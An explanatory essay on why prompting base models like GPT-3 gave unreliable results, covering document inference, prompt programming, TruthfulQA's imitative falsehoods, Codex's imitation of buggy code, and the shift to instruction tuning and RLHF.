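# Why prompting base models did not give reliable economic value, and what reinforcement learning from human feedback changed

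## Base models, prompts and the claim to be tested

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of existing text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was a base model, so it continued whatever text a user typed. Someone who wanted a summary or a translation had to write a prompt that worked as the opening of a document, one that would naturally continue with the summary or translation. Over the next two years, OpenAI trained its models further on examples and judgements from people, and the resulting models followed plain requests. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the best-known product of that work.

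According to a widespread account of this period, prompting a base model could not give reliable economic value, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changed that. RLHF trains a model on people's preferences among its outputs. The account contains several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Testing them requires some definitions, starting with what a base model computes.

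### Next-token prediction

Language models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, strictly defines a large language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next token. The function does nothing until someone builds it into a program that supplies the text and uses the probabilities. Confusingly, people also call the whole program a large language model.

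Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, describes how developers arrive at such a function. They draw passages from a very large collection of text, have the network predict each next token, and gradually adjust its parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the error shrinks. The usual measure of error is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

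where θ stands for the parameters and t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens of the passage. The sum is small when the network gave a high probability to the tokens that actually followed. Nothing in the formula refers to a request or to a correct answer. Developers call this stage pretraining. When it ends they freeze the parameters, and what they have is the base model. A prompt gives the model something to continue and leaves the parameters as they were.

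Shanahan's earlier paper *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) uses the example prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation. "An American astronaut" and "born in Ohio" are also true and good English, but neither gives the name. On Shanahan's reading, a user who types this prompt is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, rather than who walked on the Moon first.

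To turn probabilities into text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to them. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes this step, called sampling, as what follows each call to the model. The program then adds the token to the text and calls the model again. The probability of a whole continuation y₁ … yₙ after a prompt x is therefore a product:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

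An early draw can determine the rest of the text. For example, once the program has drawn "born", it is likely to continue with a place or a date rather than the name.

A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives "Neil" 60%, "an" 30% and "born" 10%. At T = 1 the program uses those probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5 "Neil" rises to about 78% and "born" falls to about 2%, while at T = 2 "Neil" falls to about 47% and "born" rises to about 19%. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can give a good answer on one run and a useless one on the next.

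### What OpenAI offered, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Before GPT-3, researchers usually took a pretrained model and trained it again for each task, on thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well a much larger model would do if the prompt alone specified the task, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text, compared with 1.5 billion and 40 gigabytes for its predecessor, GPT-2 (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*).

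A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language. A few-shot prompt also contains worked examples. For GPT-3 there were typically 10 to 100, as many as fitted within the model's 2,048-token limit. A few-shot prompt for translation lists English sentences with their French versions, then ends with an English sentence for the model to translate. Prompt engineering means choosing the wording, examples and layout of a prompt. Sometimes a short tag was enough. In the Stanford lecture *Prompting, Instruction Finetuning, and DPO/RLHF*, Sharma recalls that researchers got summaries out of GPT-2 with the tag "TL;DR:", short for "too long, didn't read".

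In June 2020 OpenAI gave other companies' software access to the GPT-3 models through an API. OpenAI (2020) advertised a "text in, text out" interface that would return a completion for any prompt, "attempting to match the pattern you gave it". Customers could "program" it with a few examples, though OpenAI warned that success varied with the complexity of the task. The API started as a free two-month private beta (The Next Web, *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API*, 2020), and OpenAI later called it the company's first commercial product. People could also type prompts into a web page called the Playground. Kevin Lacker, who had beta access, explained in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* that GPT-3 only guesses what text comes next. He therefore began each session with a ready-made text in question-and-answer form, so that an answer would naturally follow his own question.

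From the first announcement, OpenAI offered customers training as well as prompting. Customers could improve results on a particular task by training the model on their own examples or on feedback from people.

Those two options correspond to the two kinds of further training that matter most in what follows. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write the output they would like to see for each of many prompts, and the developer trains the model to predict those demonstrations. In RLHF, people compare outputs; a second network, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to score outputs as those people would, and the developer adjusts the language model until its outputs score higher. OpenAI and others also use "RLHF" for the whole sequence, SFT included. The looser usage hides a difference that shows up in the dates:

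- May and June 2020: Brown and colleagues publish the GPT-3 paper, and OpenAI opens the API in private beta.
- January 2021: OpenAI puts an early version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions, on the API in beta. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, note that the early versions had learned from demonstrations only.
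- 27 January 2022: OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default on the API and announces it in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). A footnote to the announcement discloses that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one it describes.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, as *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022) records.

So the first customers who got a GPT-3 that followed instructions were using a model trained with SFT, a year before OpenAI announced its RLHF results. Ouyang and colleagues report that they had to ask contractors to write instructions for that first round of training, because customers did not often send plain instructions to the regular GPT-3 models. Perhaps users had found that a bare instruction did not work, or perhaps they had read the documentation and never tried one.

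### Ability, elicitation and reliability

The January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT opens with an example of how GPT-3 responded to a bare instruction. OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT produced a sentence about people who went to the Moon and sent back pictures. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was trying to guess the pattern as if the prompt were text on "a random webpage".

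A list of similar requests is a reasonable guess at how a web page would continue, so it is poor evidence that GPT-3 was unable to explain the Moon landing to a child. A model may be able to do a task even if a given prompt doesn't get it to. Researchers speak of a latent capability when a model can do something under some prompt but does not do it by default, and of elicitation when they bring it out by prompting or training. Even then, the model may not do the task on every input.

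Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, without letting it look anything up. It scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with many. The parameters were the same throughout, so the gain of about seven points came entirely from the prompt. Even with the best of the three prompts, GPT-3 got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The scores alone do not show how many of those answers it lacked and how many a better prompt would have drawn out.

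For a business, a model's reliability is the share of unselected inputs on which its first output is usable. Picking the best of several outputs makes a model look much more reliable than it is. If a prompt gives a usable output on 30% of independent draws, the chance of at least one usable output in ten draws is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An enthusiast who posts the best of ten will therefore almost always have a success to show, while a company that sends the first output straight to a customer will fail 70% of the time with the same model and prompt.

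Recent models with similar ability can still differ in how well they fit the user's wishes. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared fourteen models on a shopping task that all of them did almost equally well, and found that they differed nearly threefold in how well they identified what the user wanted. On two other sets of tasks, 39% of the variation between models in identifying what the user wanted was unrelated to their ability, although the statistical support was borderline for one of the two sets.

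### Four premises

OpenAI had its own explanation of what its training had done to GPT-3. "One way of thinking about this process", OpenAI wrote in January 2022, is that it "unlocks" capabilities that the model "already had, but were difficult to elicit through prompt engineering alone". The reason it gave was one of scale: the further training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and so had limited power to teach anything new. The wider claim, that prompting could not yield reliable value and that RLHF changed this, goes beyond OpenAI's sentence and needs four premises:

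1. The ability to do the useful tasks was largely present in the base model.
2. Prompts drew that ability out only unreliably.
3. The uses that customers would pay for needed reliability.
4. RLHF supplied the reliability.

Whether the first premise holds depends partly on how ability is defined. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if prompt engineering can get the model to do it, or if fine-tuning can on much less data than pretraining used. By that standard, GPT-3 could already do nearly everything InstructGPT could, because the fine-tuning was so small. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (a direct intervention on the network's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A skill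 that appears only after a little fine-tuning therefore counts as an existing ability under the first definition but not the second. Under the second definition, the premise could turn out to be false, because it requires that for each useful task, some prompt exists that gets the base model to do it. OpenAI's 2% is some evidence for the premise, but a small amount of training can still teach a model something.

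The second premise depends as much on the quality of the prompts as on the quality of the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could do tasks such as summarizing code and answering questions about it, but that it needed more careful prompting and did not usually follow instructions on these tasks. The right prompts may simply not have been found yet, but this becomes less likely the longer skilled people search without finding them, and the possibility does not help a customer who has to do the searching.

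The third premise is about customers, so testing a model cannot establish it. A person who asks for ten slogans and keeps one loses little when nine are bad. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts in one of their training sets by use. Customers had typed most of these prompts into the Playground, an experimental page, to use an early InstructGPT. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the prompts and brainstorming 11.2%. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, where an answer is more plainly right or wrong, together made up 8%. The set excluded data from customers' finished products, so the mix may reflect what people liked to try more than what they would pay for. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that every valuable use required a dependable first answer.

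The order of events does not show whether the fourth premise or another explanation is correct. Models trained to follow instructions through demonstrations alone reached customers in 2021. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) made several changes at once. It started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series, added conversations written by its trainers, applied RLHF, and released the result free in a chat window. Wording still mattered after this training. In the same announcement, OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer it correctly after a slight rephrasing.

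## Why a prompt has to look like the start of a document

As with the Moon-landing request, GPT-3 continued a French prompt from Ouyang and colleagues with more requests. The prompt asked for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story requests in French, about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT began a story about a lost and exhausted frog.

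In another example from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt asks what a list named C is for, followed by the short piece of code that uses it. GPT-3 wrote four options labelled A to D, all variations on "to store the value of C[0]", and did not choose one. InstructGPT wrote an explanation, which they concede is not quite correct.

GPT-3's first continuation would fit on a page of writing exercises, and its second would fit in a programming quiz. But these examples are weaker evidence than they look. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, although they did not select among the outputs. They gave GPT-3 only the request, without the introductory text an experienced user would have put before it. GPT-3's output also varies between samples, and it did answer the code question about half the time.

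### The kind of document as a hidden variable

A base model behaves as if it first works out what kind of document it is in, and then continues that kind. If d stands for a kind of document, the chance of getting an answer is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, d)$$

The first factor is how likely each kind of document is, given the prompt. The second is how likely a document of that kind is to continue with the answer.

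A user's bare factual question might open an exam paper, where the next line is usually another question. It might open a forum thread, where the next line may be a correct answer, a joke or a complaint. Or it might come from a reference work, where a direct and correct answer is likely. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of document | Chance that it continues with a direct, correct answer | Probability of this kind, bare question | Probability of this kind, after examples |
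|---|---|---|---|
| Exam paper | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Forum thread | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Reference work | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Overall chance of a direct, correct answer | | 0.26 | 0.69 |

For the bare question, the sum is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.26. So the user gets a direct, correct answer about a quarter of the time, although the model produces one 80% of the time when continuing a reference work.

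If the user puts a few questions with short, correct answers before the real one, the examples count as evidence for the reference work, because exam papers and forum threads seldom look like that. Three examples that each multiply the odds of the reference work over the other two kinds by 2.7 multiply them by about 20 in total. The probability of the reference work then rises from 0.20 to 0.83, and the chance of a direct, correct answer rises to about 0.69. Another factor of 20 would bring that chance to 0.79. It can't pass 0.8, because in this example the prompt affects only the guess about the kind of document. To go higher, the user needs a better model or a kind of document that gives correct answers more often.

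The equation is a rule of probability, so it holds for any source of text, provided the kinds of document do not overlap and together cover every case. The further claim, that a model's output shifts with the prompt as a sensible reader's guesses about the document would, could be false.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proved that this happens in an artificial case. They assumed that the training text came from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple text generators that step through unseen states and emit a token at each. To predict the later tokens of a document well, a model has to infer which generator produced it. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a model can also infer a task from examples in a prompt, even though a row of separate examples does not look like any document it was trained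 on. Small networks of two different designs, trained on synthetic text, also learned tasks this way. As with large models, their results depended on the order of the examples, and sometimes no examples worked better than a few. The proof shows that next-token prediction can lead to document inference, but web text is much messier, so it does not show that this happened in GPT-3.

*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) expresses the same sum as an integral over "concepts", and defines a concept as any hidden information that helps the model with the task. This definition is so loose that almost any result will fit some choice of concepts, which makes the account hard to refute.

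The account also doesn't explain what goes on inside the network. According to the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), nobody knows for sure how models pick up a task from a prompt. One hypothesis involves induction heads, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. When researchers disabled these circuits in two openly available models, the models became much worse at learning from examples. Perhaps a network could rely heavily on this kind of copying and behave as if it had identified the document, without representing "exam paper" or "reference work" anywhere.

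### Why the web has few examples of a helper at work

OpenAI's customers wanted a document in which a request is followed immediately by a competent response. Ouyang and colleagues blame much of GPT-3's unhelpful behaviour on its training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions.

The two goals would coincide more often if web pages regularly showed instructions being followed, but the result of a written instruction usually ends up somewhere else. For example, a teacher posts an essay question online and the pupils hand in their essays on paper. Only the instruction reaches the web, often in a list with others like it, like the lists GPT-3 produced for the prompts about the frog and the Moon landing.

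Documents that answer questions are more common than documents that carry out instructions. Forums, interviews, answer keys and FAQs all put answers below questions, which is why Lacker's question-and-answer opening worked as well as it did. For other kinds of work, prompt writers had to invent a format, and some opened their prompts with sample dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant. People have posted many real dialogues of this kind since ChatGPT came out, so the training data of more recent base models includes them, but GPT-3's can have included very few.

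### Prompt programming

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, turned the document view into a method for writing prompts. They point out that GPT-3's output is a distribution over the ways any person might continue the prompt, rather than the ways one particular person would. A prompt must therefore fit the continuation the user wants but not the others.

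They illustrate this with the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. When the model fails, it mostly writes another French sentence, since the text to be translated might well be longer than one sentence. A line break after the French makes English more likely, but a passage can have several lines. Writing "this French sentence" in the instruction helps further, and so do quotation marks, although a quoted passage can contain dialogue. The most reliable prompt they found puts the label "French:" before the sentence and the label "English:" alone on the next line, so that little other than a translation would fit after it.

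Jurafsky and Martin give the same advice, using the example of translating an English hotel review. If the instruction to translate comes before the review, the model may simply extend the review in English, whereas a translation is the natural continuation when the instruction comes last.

Reynolds and McDonell measured the effect on a standard set of French sentences, using two of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models. They scored the translations on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation overlaps with a human translator's.

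| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's original format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| The same labels, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| The same labels, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A sentence introducing a "masterful French translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

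On the larger model, a prompt with two labels and no examples did better than OpenAI's format with ten examples. Reynolds and McDonell conclude that the examples were not teaching GPT-3 to translate. Ten sentences are too few to learn French from, so the model must already have had the vocabulary and grammar, and the examples mainly told it which task to do. Similarly, Jurafsky and Martin report that even examples with wrong answers can improve a model's results, apparently because they still show the task and the format.

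Giving a single example lowered the score on both models. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that GPT-3 had treated the example as an earlier part of the same story. Ten unrelated pairs of sentences are harder to mistake for a story than one pair, because they look like a list.

The experiment is limited to one task. On the smaller model, the labels alone did slightly worse than OpenAI's ten examples, a result Reynolds and McDonell do not discuss. OpenAI had also published higher scores than any of these, 36.4 and 38.3, using 64 examples, but Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test because of API restrictions.

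They noticed that GPT-3, given OpenAI's format and no examples, often made no attempt at a translation. Instead it wrote more French or a row of blanks, as if for a student to fill in. A low average score could therefore combine good translations with text that was not a translation at all. They proposed that researchers report scores with and without such cases, and predicted that leaving them out would close most of the gap between prompts with no examples and prompts with 64. They did not count these cases, so their data do not test the prediction.

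### What an opening has to settle

A translation prompt is easy to write because the task has a name and a familiar layout. In general, a prompt has to establish the task, who is writing, who is reading, the format, and where the text ends, all of which a human helper would work out or ask about.

A user can indicate the task by naming it or by giving examples. Reynolds and McDonell also suggest setting up a familiar situation that implies the task. Suppose a user wants a discussion partner who is thorough, explains things simply and points out mistakes. If the prompt lists these qualities, the model may write a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps telling the other that he is wrong, with growing exasperation. A conversation between a teacher and a student already implies all three qualities, and Reynolds and McDonell expect it to stay on course for longer.

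If a prompt's opening doesn't specify an author, the model will supply one. Reynolds and McDonell tried a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question, and asked it how humankind should make sure that advanced AI is aligned. GPT-3 put Elon Musk's name on the machine's screen. Praising the author in the prompt doesn't reliably help. In the translation test, the prompt with a "masterful" translator scored three points higher than the plain labels on the smaller model, but a fraction of a point lower on the larger one.

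The intended reader affects vocabulary and length. One of Reynolds and McDonell's examples asks for a paragraph rewritten so that a second-grader can understand it. The format matters most when a program has to process the output. To get a one-letter verdict on whether a review is positive, Jurafsky and Martin list the options "(P)" and "(N)" and end the prompt with an open bracket. Almost anything other than P or N would look strange after that bracket.

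Even a well-chosen genre does not always produce the intended kind of text. In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Arram Sabeti (2020) asked for the beginnings of stories and did not select among the results. In 4 of 24 tries he got something else, such as a summary of a story or a copyright notice, both of which appear near stories in books and on web pages.

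A base model stops only where a document of that kind would stop, even if it has already finished the task. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, instead of answering, it wrote another question about socks, answered that one, and went on to a question about the flavour of the awakened mind. They note that they had not prompted GPT-3 into a question-answering mode, so the sample understates how well it could answer. To get a single answer, a user has to write the prompt so that a recognisable marker, such as the label for the next question, will follow the answer, and then have a program cut the text there.

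Designing prompts this way takes time. Reynolds and McDonell say the greatest limitation of their method is the difficulty of designing a prompt for each type of task. General-purpose prompts were often much less effective than prompts written for one task, so a customer with ten tasks had to write and test ten prompts.

### The model as a simulator

In 2022 some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, developed the document view into a more general theory that describes a base model as a simulator. On this view, the model governs the characters in its text roughly as the laws of physics govern physical objects. A character can have goals, make plans and argue for a position, but the model doesn't share those goals or positions and will write the character's opponent equally well. The character may disappear if the scene changes.

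The theory separates the model's capability from the character's. To predict text well, a model has to predict bad writing as well as good. If the prompt suggests that a confused student is writing, the best continuation is a confused student's answer, and a more powerful model will imitate the confusion more accurately. A model can also repeat mistakes that are common in its sources. The model's ability therefore limits how well a character can perform but doesn't ensure that the character performs well. A clever character may also fail because the plot calls for it, as ambitious villains in fiction tend to.

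A more powerful base model is better at imitating whichever writer the prompt suggests, so it is more helpful to a customer only if someone writes a prompt that suggests the right writer.

The theory works best for a model that predicts its training text almost perfectly, and GPT-3 fell far short of that. Reynolds and McDonell note that it could do little reasoning between one token and the next, whereas a person can think before writing. In one demonstration, they prompted GPT-3 to find f(f(3)), where f(x) is x times x, and added "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." GPT-3 wrote out steps, as the prompt intended, but arrived at 27 instead of 81. A defender of the simulator theory could reply that GPT-3 was imitating a weak student. A single output is not enough to tell whether the model was unable to do the calculation or was imitating the wrong author, so the theory is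 difficult to test on the failures that matter to a customer.

### A forecast from July 2020

A month after the API opened, people experimenting with GPT-3 were already debating what this meant for its usefulness. One side argued that the difficulty of specifying a task would eventually limit what people got from such models more than the models' lack of ability would.

The argument divides the work between the user and the model. The user has to find an opening that, in real human writing, would probably be followed by the wanted result. The model then has to imitate human writing well enough to produce it. Developers knew how to improve the model's part by training larger models on more text, but there was no comparable programme of work for the user's part. Proponents of this argument accepted that the model's ability was still the main limit in 2020. GPT-3 could not do long addition with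 any prompt, for instance. But they thought careful prompting might already make it useful for advertising copy or editing.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose a better model raises the reference work's chance of a correct answer from 0.8 to 0.95 but makes the same guesses as before about the kind of document. The overall chance of a correct answer rises from 0.26 to 0.29 with a bare question, and from 0.69 to 0.81 with the examples in front. A user who cannot write that opening therefore misses most of the improvement.

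They expected the problem to be worst for tasks that no human can yet do. For example, most existing texts that claim to contain a design for a cheap fusion generator are by cranks or science-fiction writers, so a model that imitated text accurately would produce more of the same. A critic suggested starting the prompt with a press release from a top university. But press releases usually leave out the engineering, so the model might well produce only a convincing press release.

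The same critic objected more broadly that text completion was merely a detail of the API. OpenAI could offer a service that took pairs of inputs and desired outputs and predicted the output for a new input. With some engineering inside the model and plenty of user feedback on which outputs were correct, this service could outdo anything people achieved by adjusting prompts. The critic thought a few months of dedicated work would probably be enough.

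The reply was that pairs of inputs and outputs make a bad interface, because machine learning already works well for problems people can easily express that way, and the interesting problems are the rest. Even a written specification is not enough, according to the same reply, since software projects tend to go badly when a programmer gets a specification and delivers the finished product in a single step. The critic answered that this is a problem only because programmers are slow and expensive. If a new attempt takes almost no time or money, the user can look at the result, change the description and try again.

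Both sides were partly right. Specifying the task was a problem separate from model size, and it mattered commercially. OpenAI changed how GPT-3 handled plain instructions without building a larger model, and in January 2022 Fortune (2022) wrote that OpenAI had an alignment problem with its only commercial product, the API.

The critic was right that raw text completion would not last as the main way to use these models. An early version of InstructGPT reached customers six months after the debate. The critic was also nearly right about the method, since OpenAI used demonstrations and human feedback. ChatGPT's users do routinely look at a result, change their description and try again.

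The reply was more accurate about the interface. Customers ended up typing instructions in ordinary language rather than submitting pairs of inputs and outputs for each task. OpenAI's contractors had already written such pairs for many tasks so that customers would not have to.

The forecast's weakest assumption was that nobody had a way to make progress on specification. Ouyang and colleagues recount that researchers had been training language models on human preferences since 2019, first for narrow tasks such as summarizing text.

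## Why the likeliest continuation is often not the correct one

Even when a prompt specifies the task, the author and the format so well that the model is certain to continue with an answer, that answer can be wrong. One reason is that the model has not learned enough. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. Better training would make errors like this rarer, but even a model that predicted its training text perfectly would make other errors, because the people who wrote the text were sometimes mistaken.

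### How a perfect predictor handles a misconception

Suppose that 60% of the pages that answer a certain question repeat a misconception and 40% give the correct answer, with nothing in the prompt to show which kind of page this is. If the model gives the misconception a probability of p, its average loss on the answer is

$$L(p) = -0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1 - p)$$

The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, at about 0.67. A model that gave the misconception a probability of only 5% would be far more useful to someone who wanted the truth, but its loss would be about 1.82. Next-token training would therefore push that probability back towards 60%.

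How often the user gets the wrong answer then depends on the temperature. Suppose the user also tries an opening that resembles a medical reference work, and only 30% of pages that begin this way repeat the misconception.

| Temperature | Wrong answers, if 60% of pages are wrong | Wrong answers, if 30% of pages are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

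At a temperature of 1, the new opening halves the errors. For a user who always takes the most likely answer, it changes the model from always wrong on this question to always right. An opening that cut the share of wrong pages from 90% to 60% would not change the answer that user gets, because the misconception would still be the most likely answer.

The table groups all wordings of an answer together, but a model predicts particular wordings. Suppose 60% of pages give the correct answer, split evenly among three wordings, while the other 40% repeat the misconception in one stock phrase. The most likely wording is then the misconception, even though most pages are correct. People tend to repeat superstitions and proverbs word for word, which gives them this advantage over accurate explanations.

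### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes it likely. They wrote 817 questions to provoke such answers, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They began with questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without first testing them on the model.

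Each model's prompt contained a short series of unrelated trivia questions with correct answers, followed by the test question. The temperature was zero, so the program always chose the most likely token. Lin and colleagues judged the answers themselves, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. An answer counted as true if it stated nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true. They separately judged whether each answer was informative.

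For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. The table shows that person's results and GPT-3's, in percent.

| Who answered, and with which prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters, trivia prompt | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion, trivia prompt | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion, trivia prompt | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
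| GPT-3, 175 billion, trivia prompt | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, no prompt before the question | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |
| Person | 94 | 93 | 87 |

The helpful prompt describes a professor who answers literally, avoids common myths, and replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The harmful prompt contains sample answers from a conspiracy theorist.

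Larger GPT-3 models gave fewer true answers with the trivia prompt. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned their training text better, including its falsehoods. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The example also suggests that the larger models gave more false answers mainly because they gave informative answers more often. The smallest model's answer counts as true because it says almost nothing. Among informative answers, the true share hardly changed, at about 20%, 22%, 20% and 19% from the smallest model to the largest. The result is still bad for users, because the share of all answers that were both informative and false rose from 58.5% to 79.4%.

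The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues had removed questions that it answered correctly. On the 380 questions they had not filtered, the average truth scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.38, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.28, from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model was no longer the worst, but it still scored below the smallest.

Two further tests support the imitation account. In one, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words of each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 had said that fortune cookies come from China, which is false, but it correctly said that chocolate chip cookies come from the United States. Larger models did better on these altered questions, so the form of the questions does not explain their failures on the originals. In the other test, Lin and colleagues did not have the models write answers,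 but compared the probabilities each model gave to a fixed list of true and false answers, so a model could not gain by saying nothing. Larger models again did worse, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

There is strong evidence that increasing model size did not help with misconceptions, but weaker evidence, mainly from the multiple-choice results, that it made GPT-3 worse at answering questions about them.

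Later models did better. By early 2022 outside groups had tested four of them:

- InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences.
- WebGPT, a GPT-3 model that could search the web and read pages.
- Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered its training text more heavily for scientific and other high-quality sources.
- A model from the AI company Anthropic, which had trained it to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present.

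WebGPT did best at writing answers, but remained far behind the person. On the multiple-choice version, the largest InstructGPT, Gopher and Anthropic models improved with size, though slowly. Without the built-in prompt, Anthropic's model got worse with size, as GPT-3 had. Since the pretraining was the same with and without the prompt, this suggests that larger models had more of the correct information but did not give it by default.

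TruthfulQA is now a poor measure of how truthful a model is in general. Its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. A model that refused every question would score 100% on truth alone. The human score comes from one person who could look things up, while GPT-3 could not. Lin and colleagues warn that the questions did not come from real users and that the test does not cover long answers or extended conversations. These objections matter less for the comparison of base models in 2021, since GPT-3's training ended before anyone wrote the questions.

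### Buggy code in, buggier code out

Code avoids many disputes about what counts as true, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* tested whether Codex would write worse code if the code before it was bad. Codex had learned by next-token prediction from public Python code on GitHub, which includes plenty of bad code.

The researchers used 158 short programming problems, each with a written description, a correct solution and automatic tests. For 30 of the problems, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one or a single mistyped character. Code like this often runs without an error message but gives the wrong result. They gave Codex prompts containing three solved problems, drawn at random from those 30, followed by the description of a new problem. The three solutions were either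 all correct or all buggy. For comparison, they also gave Codex the new problem alone. In some prompts, they added an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. They sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which favours likely continuations.

Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The instruction helped only a little. With no examples, Codex also did worse than it was capable of. The paper plots these pass rates but doesn't list the numbers.

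The paper reports that the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, ordinarily solved 28.8% of problems of the same kind with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 72.3% of them. So the model could write many correct programs that it didn't usually write. Probability was still some guide to quality. For a version of Codex trained further on correct solutions, choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability, rather than one at random, raised the share of problems solved by an average of 11.6 percentage points.

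The parameters were the same in every condition, so the experiment separates ability from behaviour. If Codex solves a problem after correct examples but fails it after buggy ones, it had the ability to solve it in both cases. In terms of document inference, the bugs are evidence of a careless author, who would usually make more mistakes.

This account can also explain why the difference grew. Suppose a careful author's code is correct 95% of the time and a careless author's 50% of the time. Suppose also that a model of skill s writes what the author would have written with probability s, and otherwise writes code that fails. Its success rates are then 0.95s after correct examples and 0.5s after buggy ones, so the difference is 0.45s, which grows with skill. With s = 0.3, the rates are about 29% and 15%. With s = 0.8, they are 76% and 40%. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which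 larger models do worse, describes the same pattern in the Codex results. Larger models wrote more correct code even after buggy examples, but the difference from their performance after correct examples was wider. The paper classes this as unwanted imitation.

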